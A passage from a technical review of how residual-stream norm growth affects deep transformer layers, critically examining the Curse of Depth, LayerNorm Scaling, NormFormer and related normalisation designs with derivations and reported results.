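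Two training experiments could separate the explanations. The first would multiply every sub-layer's output by the current norm of the residual stream, so that a given output always has the same size relative to the stream. The gains would then no longer need to grow to compensate for the stream's larger norm. If they still rose and turned in the same way with depth, compensation could not be the reason.

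The other test would shuffle the layer numbers in LayerRoPE's formula, so that layer 3 might receive the factors for layer 17. Every layer would still have a distinct code, but the factors would no longer rise or fall with the size of the stream. If the model performed as well as before, the benefit would come from the distinct codes. If the benefit disappeared, and setting the factors from the measured norm instead of the layer number restored it, LayerRoPE would work mainly by matching each layer's input and output to the size of the stream.

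## The view that growth weakens deep layers

If later layers need larger outputs to affect a residual stream whose norm has grown, a model whose later layers don't produce larger outputs will have weak deep layers. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that most current language models have this problem. In their account, nearly half the layers contribute much less than the rest because Pre-LN lets the variance of the stream grow. Figliolia and Millidge also see poor use of depth as a structural consequence of norm growth.

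### Removing single layers

Sun, Song and colleagues tested Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models by deleting one layer at a time, without further training, and scoring the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Deleting a layer after about the 18th usually lowered the score only slightly and sometimes raised it, while deleting an early layer lowered it much more. Larger models had more layers that could be deleted with little effect. In contrast, BERT-Large, a Post-LN model that they tested on reading comprehension, depended most on its deep layers.

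BERT-Large differs from the other models in much more than its normalisation. The researchers therefore trained two LLaMA-style models with 130 million parameters that differed only in whether they used Pre-LN or Post-LN. The Post-LN model again depended mainly on its deep layers. In the Pre-LN model, deleting almost any layer after the first made little difference on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. This is good evidence that the position of the normalisation matters, but scores on ARC-Easy had little room to fall, because guessing gives about 25 per cent and even a fine-tuned Pre-LN model with 250 million parameters reached only 40 per cent.

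The choice of test matters for large models too. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that deleting certain single layers sharply reduced scores on maths and programming problems, while summaries stayed largely stable. The dispensable layers included some early ones in Qwen as well as some deep ones in Llama. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) finds that middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and for generating text. MMLU requires only a one-letter answer, so it can miss damage that appears when a model has to write out a whole solution.

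### Angles between layers

Sun, Song and colleagues also measured how much the stream changes direction across layers. They used angular distance, which is the angle between a token's vectors at two layers divided by 180 degrees. Averaged over 256,000 tokens, this distance fell below 0.2 after layer 18 in DeepSeek-7B. Nearly half the layers of Qwen3-8B were within 0.2 of the previous layer, and the distance approached zero in the last third of LLaMA2-13B.

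A distance of 0.2 is an angle of 36 degrees, so these distances are larger than they sound. If every layer added an output orthogonal to the stream and as long as the starting vector, layer l would turn the stream by arctan(1/√l). That angle is already below 36 degrees at layer 2, and it falls to 13 degrees at layer 18 (a distance of 0.07) and 9 degrees at layer 40 (a distance of 0.05). Neighbouring layers can therefore look very similar even when each one adds something entirely new.

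Gahtan and colleagues likewise warn against taking a low effective depth as evidence that a model leaves layers unused.

### What late layers affect

Csordás and colleagues tested influence more directly in Llama 3.1 70B by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the output of each later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the later outputs much less than skipping one in the first half, but it changed the prediction for the current token about as much. So the late layers affect the prediction, but they work largely independently of one another.

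The researchers then skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the top. The architecture partly explains this, because information can reach later tokens only through attention, and a late layer has few attention modules above it. But the intermediate predictions also began to resemble the final ones at around the same depth, which supports the view that the second half mostly refines the current prediction.

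*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found weak late layers in protein language models as well, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Models that do not generate sequences from left to right also had a weak region among the early layers. Norm growth can't explain that region, because few layers have added to the residual stream by that point.

Extra depth does not seem to give language models new kinds of computation. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen2.5 14B from that of the 1.5B model, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The larger model appears to spread similar steps over more layers. Llama also did not shift its computation to later layers for harder maths problems or questions with more steps.

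*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended these tests to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The fraction of layers counted as effective was roughly stable across model sizes and levels of difficulty, and training on long written-out reasoning did not raise it. But the fraction depends heavily on how "effective" is defined. For Qwen2.5-32B on school maths problems, it was 73 per cent when measured by the point where layers begin to reinforce the stream, and 91 or 94 per cent when measured by intermediate predictions. Hu and colleagues describe their measures as somewhat unstable.

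*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) concludes instead that easier tasks finish in earlier layers. On multiple-choice questions, early layers raise the valid answer letters to the top of the ranking, and later layers select one. These findings are compatible with the Llama results if the steps within a problem finish at different depths but harder problems don't use more layers overall.

### The variance recurrence

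To explain the weak layers, Sun, Song and colleagues derive a rule for how the coordinate variance σ² changes from one layer to the next. With constants set to 1, it is

σ²_{l+1} = σ²_l (1 + 1/σ_l)

They prove that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially, and then base their main argument on the exponential case.

The term 1/σ is surprising, because the paper assumes that the stream and the weights are independent. If a layer adds an output with standard deviation s and correlation ρ with the stream, the variance becomes

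σ²_{l+1} = σ²_l + s² + 2ρsσ_l

When the outputs are independent, the correlation ρ is zero and the variance rises by s² per layer. This is the linear growth that Xiong and colleagues derived for untrained networks. The 1/σ term comes from the last part of the formula and appears only when ρ is positive.

Even with that correlation, the rule does not give exponential growth. Taking the square root of both sides gives

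σ_{l+1} = σ_l √(1 + 1/σ_l) ≈ σ_l + ½

The standard deviation therefore grows linearly and the variance quadratically, as they do when layer outputs are aligned and equal in size. Starting from a variance of 1, the rule gives a variance of 64 at layer 16 and 250 at layer 32.

The paper's exponential limit would be about 2.1 billion at layer 32. This upper limit is valid but very loose, because it applies the first layer's growth factor of 2 at every layer, while the growth factor has fallen to 1.06 by layer 32.

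Exponential growth in Pre-LN requires differences between layers, such as larger weights in deeper ones, but the proof holds the scale of the weights constant. Sun, Song and colleagues measured steep growth in their 130-million-parameter Pre-LN model and describe it as exponential at three points in training, but the recurrence does not explain those measurements.

### From a bounded derivative to an identity map

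The next step concerns the Jacobian of a Pre-LN sub-layer, which is the identity matrix plus a term that contains the derivative of the normalisation and therefore a factor of 1/σ. Multiplying the limits for all layers gives a limit on the derivative of the final output y_L with respect to the first input x₁:

‖∂y_L/∂x₁‖ ≤ ∏ (1 + A/σ_l + B/σ_l²)

The proof treats A and B, which depend on the weights, as constants. If the variance grows exponentially, the product converges to a constant M, however many layers the network has. The paper concludes that very deep layers act almost as identity maps, which return their input unchanged.

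A bound on the norm of the product of all the layers' derivatives does not show that each layer is close to the identity. For example, a rotation by 90 degrees has a derivative of norm 1, and so does a stack of a thousand such rotations, but none of these rotations is close to the identity.

A better argument uses the individual factors of the product. If A and B stay fixed, the Jacobian of layer l differs from the identity by an amount that shrinks as σ grows. But if the weights stay fixed, the variance grows at most quadratically, and the product then has no constant limit M. If the weights grow enough to make the variance grow exponentially, A and B grow too, and the layers need not approach the identity. The argument therefore supports only the weaker claim that layers with outputs of fixed size approach the identity gradually, at a rate of about 1/l when the variance grows quadratically.

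Sun, Song and colleagues support their conclusion with heat maps of Jacobians from LLaMA2-7B, which look increasingly diagonal in deeper layers. These images can make a layer seem less active than it is. They show averages over tokens, so entries that are positive for some tokens and negative for others cancel out, while the 1s on the diagonal remain. Small entries can also have a large combined effect, because the matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Random entries of ±1/64 would be almost invisible beside a diagonal of 1s, but together they would add a second change of about the same length to any small change in the input.

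*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead measured the total distance from the identity, which counts every entry. This distance fell with depth in the models tested, so deep Pre-LN layers can indeed move towards the identity.

### LayerNorm Scaling

Sun, Song and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling as a remedy. With layers counted from 1, its factor on the normalised input is 1/√l, so layer 4 receives an input half the usual size, and layer 16 receives a quarter. The method adds no learned parameters. It lowered perplexity in every language model they tried:

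| Model | Training tokens | Perplexity without scaling | Perplexity with LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 130M | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| LLaMA 250M | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| LLaMA 350M | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| LLaMA 1B | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6 billion | 20.62 | 19.57 |

In an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50. That is a large difference, but fewer than three tokens per parameter covers only the early part of a normal training schedule. The LLaMA comparisons also used the same learning rate for every method at each model size, which may have suited some methods better than others.

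The advantage persisted after fine-tuning. Average accuracy on seven tasks rose from 36.9 to 43.1 per cent in the 250-million-parameter model and from 43.0 to 44.9 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter model. Nearly half of the smaller model's gain came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The Pre-LN model scored 38 per cent on BoolQ, which is below chance and almost the same as the score of models whose training had failed. Without BoolQ, the smaller model's average gain was 3.9 points.

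LayerNorm Scaling also reduced the variance at the last layer of the 130-million-parameter model from as much as 175 to about 25. Deleting deep layers did more damage than in the Pre-LN model, which suggests that the model with LayerNorm Scaling relied on them more. The paper also reports angular distances above 0.6 between most neighbouring layers. Under the paper's definition, 0.6 is a turn of 108 degrees, and a layer's output would have to be longer than the residual stream to turn it that far. The plotted distances may use a different scale.

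In the recurrence above, the extra factor makes the variance grow linearly instead of quadratically. At layer 32, the variance is 32 instead of 250. The paper also tries to prove that the bound on the derivative no longer converges to a constant. But the sum in its final expression does converge, so the bound for the scaled network also converges to a constant.

LayerNorm Scaling shrinks the inputs of deep layers, and it is not obvious why this should make those layers stronger. If all outputs are independent and have a variance of 1 before scaling, the relative update at layer 32 is 18 per cent in Pre-LN. LayerNorm Scaling reduces the norm of the stream, but it also multiplies the output of layer 32 by 0.18, so the relative update falls to 8 per cent. Any benefit to deep layers must therefore arise during training. Srivastava and Kanan found that the learned gains can also undo much of the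 scaling.

### Other explanations for the gain

A comparison with scaled initialisation suggests that lower variance is not the main reason for the improvement. Scaled initialisation starts certain output matrices at 1/√(2L) of their usual size in a network with L layers and leaves them free to grow afterwards. Sun, Song and colleagues report these perplexities:

| Method | LLaMA 130M | LLaMA 250M |
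|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 26.73 | 21.92 |
| Scaled initialisation | 26.04 | 20.98 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 25.76 | 20.35 |
| Both | 25.80 | 20.79 |

Scaled initialisation alone achieved 71 per cent of the gain in the smaller model and 60 per cent in the larger one. Yet in the 130-million-parameter model, the variance in deep layers still grew as it did in ordinary Pre-LN. Most of the gain over Pre-LN in models this small therefore doesn't seem to require a small final variance. The gap between the two methods was wider in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on 20 billion tokens, where perplexity was 19.30 with a related form of scaled initialisation and 17.28 with LayerNorm Scaling.

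The remaining difference of 0.28 at 130 million parameters may be partly noise. In another run, the researchers applied the factor 1/√l before the normalisation, which should cancel it almost completely, but perplexity still changed by 0.24, from 26.73 to 26.97.

Applying the factor to the outputs of attention and the MLP lowered perplexity only to 26.53, compared with 25.76 for LayerNorm Scaling, which applies it to their inputs. Scaling the outputs should limit the variance more directly, so the smaller inputs seem to have some benefit beyond producing smaller outputs.

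*Beneath the Surface* (Han, Costello and Costello, 2025) traces that benefit to attention. An attention head compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from others, and both depend on the normalised input. Scaling that input by 1/√l therefore multiplies the comparison scores by 1/l. Without this scaling, the scores in later layers of the paper's 2-billion-parameter Llama models became very large, so heads put almost all their weight on one token. Scaling only the layer outputs did not prevent this.

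They then added QK normalisation, which rescales the queries and keys directly. With this change, an ordinary model, a model with scaled input weights and a model with scaled output weights reached very similar losses. Han and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm Scaling is mostly an indirect way of controlling attention scores. Their post on a company blog gives no loss figures, and they did not combine LayerNorm Scaling with QK normalisation. Still, their explanation fits the difference between scaling inputs and scaling outputs.

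This view fits vision transformers less well. In a small image classifier, Sun, Song and colleagues found that scaling the inputs lowered accuracy from 67.9 to 66.4 per cent. Scaling the outputs raised it to 68.8 per cent and cut the variance in deep layers from over 3,000 to below 150. Limiting the outputs may therefore help more where growth is extreme.

In the most informative independent replication, *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models for much longer, using 200 and 400 billion tokens for models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. LayerNorm Scaling lowered the loss from 2.18 to 2.16 in the smaller model but raised it from 1.96 to 1.97 in the larger one. In the larger model, it raised accuracy on synthetic reasoning tasks from 34.8 to 44.4 per cent but lowered accuracy on maths word problems from 13.8 to 11.0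 per cent.

The scaled models also used their later layers less than the ordinary models. Their intermediate predictions matched their final predictions at earlier layers, and their depth score, which measures how deep in the network the influential layers are, was lower. This is the opposite of what LayerNorm Scaling is supposed to achieve.

*IMU-1* (2026), a training recipe for small language models, includes LayerNorm Scaling and suggests that it may help more in deeper networks. But in the very narrow models that Srivastava and Kanan trained, LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while LayerRoPE did better with a larger stream.

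### Deeper models and lower variance

Muhtar and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *The Curse of Depth*, trained Pre-LN models with 12 to 32 layers at a fixed width. They replaced each layer with the linear function that best reproduced its output, and counted the layer as useful if the loss rose by more than 10 per cent. The share of useful layers, which they call the usefulness score, fell from 0.75 with 12 layers to 0.53 with 32.

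Perplexity still improved, from 13.72 to 13.47, as the number of parameters rose from 900 million to 2.3 billion. The number of useful layers also rose, from 9 in the 12-layer model to 17 in the 32-layer model by their scores, or from 12 to 18 by the paper's table. The table's figure for the 12-layer model doesn't match that model's score. These results show diminishing returns from extra layers, but not whether the extra parameters would have helped more in a wider model.

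Two features of the scores make deep models look worse. The threshold for counting a layer as useful is high, since a 10 per cent increase in loss from a perplexity of 13.47 raises perplexity by about 30 per cent. If a deeper network divides the same work among more layers, fewer of them will pass this threshold. The causal score, which measures how much skipping a layer changes later ones, includes a factor of 1/√N for a model with N layers, so going from 12 to 32 layers lowers the score by 39 per cent even if the average effect stays the same.

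In a separate comparison at a fixed 1.2 billion parameters, doubling the depth from 16 to 32 layers lowered average accuracy on two tests by half a point. This is clearer evidence against simply adding layers, although the deeper model also had to be narrower to keep the same number of parameters.

Muhtar and colleagues then studied several changes that reduce the variance of the last layer. They group these under "sparsity", because each one reduces the number of active weights, connections or independent computations:

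| Change | Variance | Perplexity | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0 to 0.1 | Lower | 15.63 to 14.83 | 0.75 to 0.81 |
| Weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 | Lower still | 14.83 to 15.55 | 0.81 to 0.69 |
| Context from 256 to 2,048 tokens | Lower | 18.51 to 14.51 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| Context from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens | Lower still | 14.51 to 16.30 | 0.81 to 0.75 |
| Grouped-query attention, 1 to 16 heads per group | About half | 14.52 to 14.47 | 0.81 to 0.87 |
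| Experts, 400 million active parameters | About a sixth | 17.56 to 15.89 | 0.87 to 0.94 |
| Experts, 1 billion active parameters | About a third | 14.52 to 13.82 | 0.81 to 0.94 |

In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. The table includes only the extreme case of 16 heads per group.

Lower variance goes with better use of depth in most rows, but not in those with strong weight decay or very long contexts. Muhtar and colleagues call these exceptions over-damping, meaning that measures which lower variance also restrict what the model can learn. Their explanation may be right, but it implies that low variance alone does not make layers useful.

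Each change also does more than reduce variance. Mixture-of-experts models have many more total parameters, 7 billion against 1 billion in the larger comparison. The runs with longer contexts used fewer training steps to keep computation constant. Variance in deep layers grows during training, so fewer steps could account for some of the reduction in variance. The improvement from grouped-query attention is one more useful layer out of 16.

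The theory behind these experiments has a similar limitation. Its main theorem concerns a network without normalisation, in which a residual stream with a larger norm produces larger outputs. Pre-LN removes that feedback, and Muhtar and colleagues describe the theorem as an abstract stand-in for a real transformer.

### Cause or accompaniment

Norm growth can weaken a deep layer if the layer's output does not grow with the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, late layers made small updates relative to the stream and had little effect on later computation. Csordás and colleagues, like Figliolia and Millidge, point to weight decay as an obstacle to larger outputs. But a rising norm does not necessarily make the relative update smaller, as measurements of GPT-2 XL show.

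Changing how a model is trained can also change how it uses depth, even if the normalisation stays the same. Kapl and colleagues built Pre-LN models gradually, by repeatedly inserting copies of the middle layers during training. With the better of their two methods, the 1.7-billion-parameter model matched the loss of an ordinary model and scored 18.6 per cent on maths word problems, compared with 13.8 per cent for the ordinary model. On one reasoning task, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, while the gradually built models kept improving up to the last layer. Late layers in Pre-LN models are therefore not always weak. The comparison does not rule out that building the models gradually also changed the norms.

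The training objective also affects how many layers a model uses. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers on maths problems, some to predict only the answer and others to predict the question as well. The answer-only models used more of their layers when processing the answer. On problems longer than those in training, a standard transformer that learned to predict only answers was 48 per cent accurate, compared with 41 per cent for one that also learned to predict questions. Predicting the largely arbitrary wording of a question may take up layers that the model could otherwise use to solve the problem.

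Keeping the norm of the residual stream small does not guarantee that late layers have strong effects either. *DepthBench* (2026) found that the later layers of DeepNorm and KEEL, two designs based on Post-LN, did not have higher causal scores than those of Pre-LN, and that swapping them did no more damage. In 32-layer models, about 1 per cent of late-layer causal scores exceeded 0.45 in Pre-LN, compared with 7 per cent in hyper-connections, which keep several parallel streams, and 16 per cent in attention residuals, which give each layer a selective combination of earlier outputs. How layers combine earlier outputs may therefore matter more than the norm of the sum.

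Results from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles both images and text, also count against a simple link. When Sun, Song and colleagues removed single layers, the language part showed the usual weak deep layers, but the vision part was about equally sensitive at every depth, although it also uses Pre-LN.

Single layers may also have little effect because many of them do similar work. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* finds that loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to depth and attributes this to similar layers averaging out one another's errors. Removing one layer from such a group would do little damage even if the group were essential. If so, late layers would look weak in single-layer tests even if the norm of the stream did not grow.

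## NormFormer and the normalisation of layer outputs

In a Pre-LN model, only the weights limit the size of what a sub-layer adds to the residual stream. From 2021 onwards, several designs put extra normalisation inside or after the sub-layers, so they can be used to test how much norm growth matters. Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021) described one of the earliest, *NormFormer*, which they built to even out gradients. They said little about activation norms.

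### The gradient mismatch

Shleifer and colleagues compared gradients near the start of training in 12-layer language models with 125 million parameters. In Post-LN, the gradients for the MLP's second weight matrix were much larger in late layers than in early ones, while in Pre-LN they were larger in the early layers. They argue that such differences can destabilise training, especially in mixed precision, where much of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers with a limited range.

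This seems to contradict Xiong and colleagues, whose theory predicts gradients of about the same size in the deeper layers of an untrained Pre-LN model. But that prediction leaves out a small contribution from each layer, and the contributions add up. Take the network from their calculation without its attention modules, so that the squared norm of the stream after l layers is q_l · d, with q_l = 1 + l/2. Let g_l be the gradient with respect to the stream at that point. On its way back through layer l + 1, the gradient splits into two parts. One follows the main path unchanged. The other passes through the MLP, where ReLU halves its expected squared norm, and then through the normalisation layer, which divides the squared norm by q_l. The two parts are uncorrelated on average, so

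E‖g_l‖² = E‖g_{l+1}‖² · (1 + 1/(2q_l)) = E‖g_{l+1}‖² · q_{l+1}/q_l

Multiplying these factors for all the layers above l gives

‖g_l‖ / ‖g_L‖ ≈ √(q_L/q_l) ≈ ‖x_L‖ / ‖x_l‖

The gradient grows backwards through the network by the same factor as the residual stream grows forwards. In a 12-layer network, the gradient is about 2.2 times as large after the first layer as at the top, but only 1.3 times as large after the sixth. Gradients are therefore similar across the deeper layers and larger in the early ones. Kim and colleagues measured the same pattern in a 1.5-billion-parameter Pre-LN model at initialisation, so the mismatch does not depend on training.

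Whether the mismatch does much harm is less clear. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, which removes most of any constant difference between layers. Post-LN models also provide some evidence that large gradients alone don't make training fail. In *DeepNet*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) trained translation models with an 18-layer encoder and an 18-layer decoder. The ordinary Post-LN model failed to train, but a version with smaller initial weights in its lower layers trained successfully, even though the gradients in its last few layers were larger. They concluded that the failure came from large changes in the model's output after the first updates.

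### Three additions to each layer

NormFormer keeps the input normalisation of Pre-LN and changes the two sub-layers to

x ← x + LN(W_O [γ₁h₁, …, γₙhₙ])

x ← x + W₂ LN(φ(W₁ LN(x) + b₁)) + b₂

Here h₁ to hₙ are the outputs of the attention heads, computed from LN(x), and W_O is the matrix that combines them. The function φ is the MLP's activation function.

The outer LN in the attention formula normalises the attention module's output before it is added to the stream, so the LN's gain and bias set the size of that output regardless of what the module computes. This is the only one of NormFormer's three additions that directly limits an output.

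The factors γ₁ to γₙ, which NormFormer calls HeadScale, are learned numbers, one per head, that start at 1. They only set how much each head counts relative to the others. Multiplying all of them by 10 would change nothing, because the normalisation after attention cancels any common factor. They don't limit activation norms, and W_O could absorb them entirely.

The third addition normalises the MLP's hidden vector between its two matrices. This controls the size of W₂'s input, but W₂ can still lengthen the vector by any factor before it is added to the stream. In GPT-2 XL, the MLPs account for most of what the later layers add. If the same is true in NormFormer, the design does not limit the main source of growth.

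### What the gains learned

The hidden-layer gains can correct the mismatch. The gradient with respect to the entry of W₂ that connects hidden unit i to coordinate j is hᵢgⱼ, where hᵢ is the unit's value and gⱼ is the gradient arriving from the stream. A gain of 0.5 halves hᵢ and so halves this gradient. In the trained models, the gains were smaller in early layers than in late ones, as expected if they compensate for large early gradients.

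The gains after attention were below 1 in every layer. The HeadScale factors varied more than the other gains and had no relation to depth. Shleifer and colleagues suggest that these factors increase the weight of heads that happened to start with useful values.

Between steps 950 and 1,000, NormFormer had larger gradients than Pre-LN in the MLPs of later layers. Its gradients for the attention weights were smaller in all layers, including those where Pre-LN's were already small.

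The hidden-layer gains also affect the norm of the residual stream. If the gain rises with depth, the W₂ matrices of later layers receive longer vectors and produce longer outputs, unless W₂ shrinks to compensate. A change meant to correct gradients can therefore add to norm growth. Shleifer and colleagues did not report the norm of the stream, so it isn't known whether this happened.

### Perplexity from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters

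Shleifer and colleagues trained every model in a comparison for the same GPU time. NormFormer's extra operations slow each training step by 2 to 6 per cent, so it takes slightly fewer steps. For the three smaller sizes, they tuned the learning rate of both designs, and the best rates were three to five times those published for GPT-3.

| Parameters | Pre-LN, GPT-3 learning rate | Pre-LN, higher learning rate | NormFormer | NormFormer with residual scaling |
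|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 21.11 | 21.09 | 20.34 | 20.11 |
| 355M | 15.41 | 14.85 | 14.54 | 14.52 |
| 1.3B | 12.56 | 12.21 | 11.94 | No improvement |
| 2.7B | 10.99 | Diverged | 10.73 | Not used |

Compared with the tuned baseline, NormFormer lowers validation perplexity by 0.75 at 125 million parameters, 0.31 at 355 million and 0.27 at 1.3 billion. At the two larger sizes, raising the ordinary model's learning rate lowered perplexity more than NormFormer did.

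The 2.7-billion-parameter comparison is weaker. Pre-LN diverged at NormFormer's learning rate of 0.0006, so its result comes from a run at the published rate of 0.00016. Shleifer and colleagues acknowledge that a rate in between might have worked better. Both models in the table use squared ReLU activations. A longer pair of runs shows a wider gap, 10.92 against 10.55, but only NormFormer used squared ReLU in those runs.

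The gain is large for the number of parameters added. Widening the 125-million-parameter baseline from 768 to 780 coordinates added more than 2 million parameters and improved perplexity by only 0.08. NormFormer added about 100,000. (The abstract gives the increase as 0.4 per cent and the body as less than 0.07 per cent. The listed model sizes agree much better with the smaller figure.)

The paper's headline savings use different baselines:

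- At 1.3 billion parameters, NormFormer reached the perplexity of the tuned Pre-LN model 24 per cent faster.
- The same model reached the zero-shot accuracy of GPT-3 at that size, meaning accuracy on tasks without any examples, 60 per cent faster. GPT-3 is an easier target, because its published learning rate was too low on this data.
- The body of the paper says that NormFormer needs only 60 per cent of the compute to match the lowest perplexity of a Pre-LN language model. That is a saving of 40 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the 24 per cent in the abstract.

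NormFormer lowered the perplexity of masked language models, which fill in missing words, from 3.42 to 3.31. After fine-tuning, the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 83.8 to 85.7. More than half of that rise came from CoLA, the task of judging whether sentences are grammatical. Without CoLA, the average gain is about 0.9 points.

### Learning rates and ablations

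To test stability, Shleifer and colleagues raised the learning rate by 0.00005 at every step until the loss exploded. NormFormer stayed stable at higher rates than Pre-LN. In the 125-million-parameter Pre-LN model, the failure began in the first layer, where the products of queries and keys exceeded the 16-bit range. Few sub-layers have added to the residual stream at that point, so norm growth with depth was not the cause.

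The ablations, in which they removed one component at a time, point the same way. These runs used 125-million-parameter models, a shorter training budget and a different validation set:

| Model | Perplexity | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|
| NormFormer with residual scaling | 15.88 | – |
| Without normalisation after attention | 15.92 | 0.04 |
| Without normalisation inside the MLP | 16.14 | 0.26 |
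| Without residual scaling | 16.20 | 0.32 |
| Without HeadScale | 16.22 | 0.34 |
| Pre-LN | 16.37 | 0.49 |

The only component that caps what enters the residual stream contributes almost nothing to the gain. HeadScale contributes most, although the existing weights could absorb its factors, so its benefit must come from how it changes training. The losses from removing each component individually add up to 0.96, about twice the total gain, so the components work partly in combination. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much of a difference like 0.04 is noise.

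NormFormer with residual scaling had a perplexity 0.32 to 0.49 lower than Pre-LN across six configurations that varied in learning rate, warm-up, gradient clipping and training budget. Adding three more normalisation layers, for the queries, keys and values, did not lower perplexity further.

### Residual scaling

Residual scaling multiplies the old stream by a learned factor before the MLP output joins it:

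x ← λ ⊙ x + W₂ LN(φ(W₁ LN(x) + b₁)) + b₂

The vector λ has one entry per coordinate, and each entry starts at 1. Values below 1 shrink the old content, so new outputs gain influence without needing a larger norm. Training sets these values, whereas the experiment proposed earlier for the overwriting argument would use a fixed factor.

In the models with 125 and 355 million parameters, the average λ was lower in later layers, so these models learned to shrink the stream there, as the overwriting argument predicts. But the benefit was clear only in the smaller model, where perplexity fell by 0.23, compared with 0.02 in the larger. At 1.3 billion parameters, λ was larger in deep layers, and residual scaling did not help. It also failed at large scale when Shleifer and colleagues added it to ordinary Pre-LN, so a conflict with NormFormer's other additions does not explain the failure.

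Neither using a single scaling factor per layer nor also scaling the residual stream before attention fixed the problem. Residual scaling also made training less stable at every model size in the learning-rate test. In the masked language model, it lowered perplexity slightly but reduced the GLUE average from 85.7 to 84.6.

### Related designs from 2021 and 2022

NormFormer was not the first design to normalise outputs. Several groups worked on similar ideas at about the same time, with different placements:

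| Design | Attention update | MLP update |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich-LN | x + Norm(Attn(Norm(x))) | x + Norm(MLP(Norm(x))) |
| NormFormer | x + Norm(Attn(Norm(x))) | x + W₂ Norm(φ(W₁ Norm(x))) |
| Swin V2 | x + Norm(Attn(x)) | x + Norm(MLP(x)) |
| DeepNorm | Norm(αx + Attn(x)) | Norm(αx + MLP(x)) |
| Sub-LN | x + W_O Norm(Heads(Norm(x))) | x + W₂ Norm(φ(W₁ Norm(x))) |

Sandwich-LN has the same layer structure as Peri-LN and appeared months before NormFormer. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021) needed it to train CogView, a 48-layer text-to-image model with 4 billion parameters. In 16-bit arithmetic, an ordinary Pre-LN version failed within 1,000 steps. Values in the deep layers reached 10,000 to 100,000, and calculating their variance in the final LayerNorm caused an overflow.

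Ding and colleagues attribute these values to the direction of a sub-layer's input. Normalisation fixes the input's length, but a few coordinates can still dominate it. The sub-layer enlarges those coordinates and adds them back to the residual stream, so they dominate the next input even more. Normalising each sub-layer's output interrupts this cycle. In a 500-million-parameter model, it barely changed how fast training converged, so they present it as a safeguard rather than a way to improve the model. Shleifer and colleagues also tried normalising the final MLP output, as in Sandwich-LN, but it did not help their language models.

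In *Swin Transformer V2*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) reported the same growth in image models. In a large Pre-LN model, activations in the layer with the highest values were 10,000 times as large as those in the layer with the lowest. A version with 658 million parameters could not complete training. They moved the normalisation from the input of each sub-layer to its output, and computed attention from the angle between queries and keys so that the lengths of these vectors no longer affected it.

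The new placement stabilised training, but on its own it raised the small model's image-classification accuracy only from 83.2 to 83.3 per cent. The new form of attention raised it to 83.6. Sandwich-LN reached 82.6, below plain Pre-LN. Liu and colleagues suspect that its many norms reduce what the model can express.

DeepNorm, the method in *DeepNet*, is a form of Post-LN that uses a constant α to weight the existing residual stream more heavily than the new layer output. For a language model with N layers, α is (2N)^(1/4), or about 3.8 at 100 layers. The method also shrinks the initial weights. Wang and colleagues used it to train transformers with up to 1,000 layers.

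*DeepNet: Scaling Transformers to 1,000 Layers* tested deep NormFormer models on translation, with the same settings for every method. With 18 layers each in the encoder and decoder, NormFormer scored 28.3 BLEU, compared with 28.1 for Pre-LN. With 50 layers each, it was slightly behind, at 27.8 against 28.0. With 100 layers each, it diverged, so the extra norms don't guarantee stability in very deep networks. Pre-LN still reached 27.4 at that depth, and DeepNorm reached 28.9.

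Sub-LN has NormFormer's MLP, but in attention it normalises before the output matrix instead of after it. Neither sub-layer has a cap on its final output. It also starts with larger weights than usual, by a factor of about 2 in a 24-layer model, so that each early update changes the network proportionally less. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Foundation Transformers*, compared it with both earlier designs on four tasks without examples:

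| Layers | Pre-LN | NormFormer | Sub-LN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 59.0% | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| 48 | 61.6% | 62.7% | 64.1% |
| 72 | 64.1% | 65.4% | 65.8% |

NormFormer outperformed Pre-LN by 1.1 to 1.3 points at the same learning rate, which is good independent support for its original results. Its stability advantage did not reappear, since both NormFormer and Pre-LN diverged at 24 layers when the learning rate doubled to 0.001. Sub-LN trained at that rate, so its lead reflects both its design and a higher learning rate that the other two could not use.

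### Why Peri-LN should stabilise gradients

The case for normalising every output became stronger in 2025, when Kim and colleagues compared Peri-LN systematically with the older placements. Part of their argument concerns the gradient of W₂ in the last layer. Let h be the hidden vector of the MLP, a = W₂h its output, p the predicted probabilities and y the correct answer. In Pre-LN, their formula for the gradient of a single weight is

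hᵢ(pⱼ − yⱼ)

which grows in proportion to h. In Peri-LN, the gradient is at most

4γ√d · ‖h‖ / ‖a‖

If h becomes ten times longer, a does too, and the limit stays the same.

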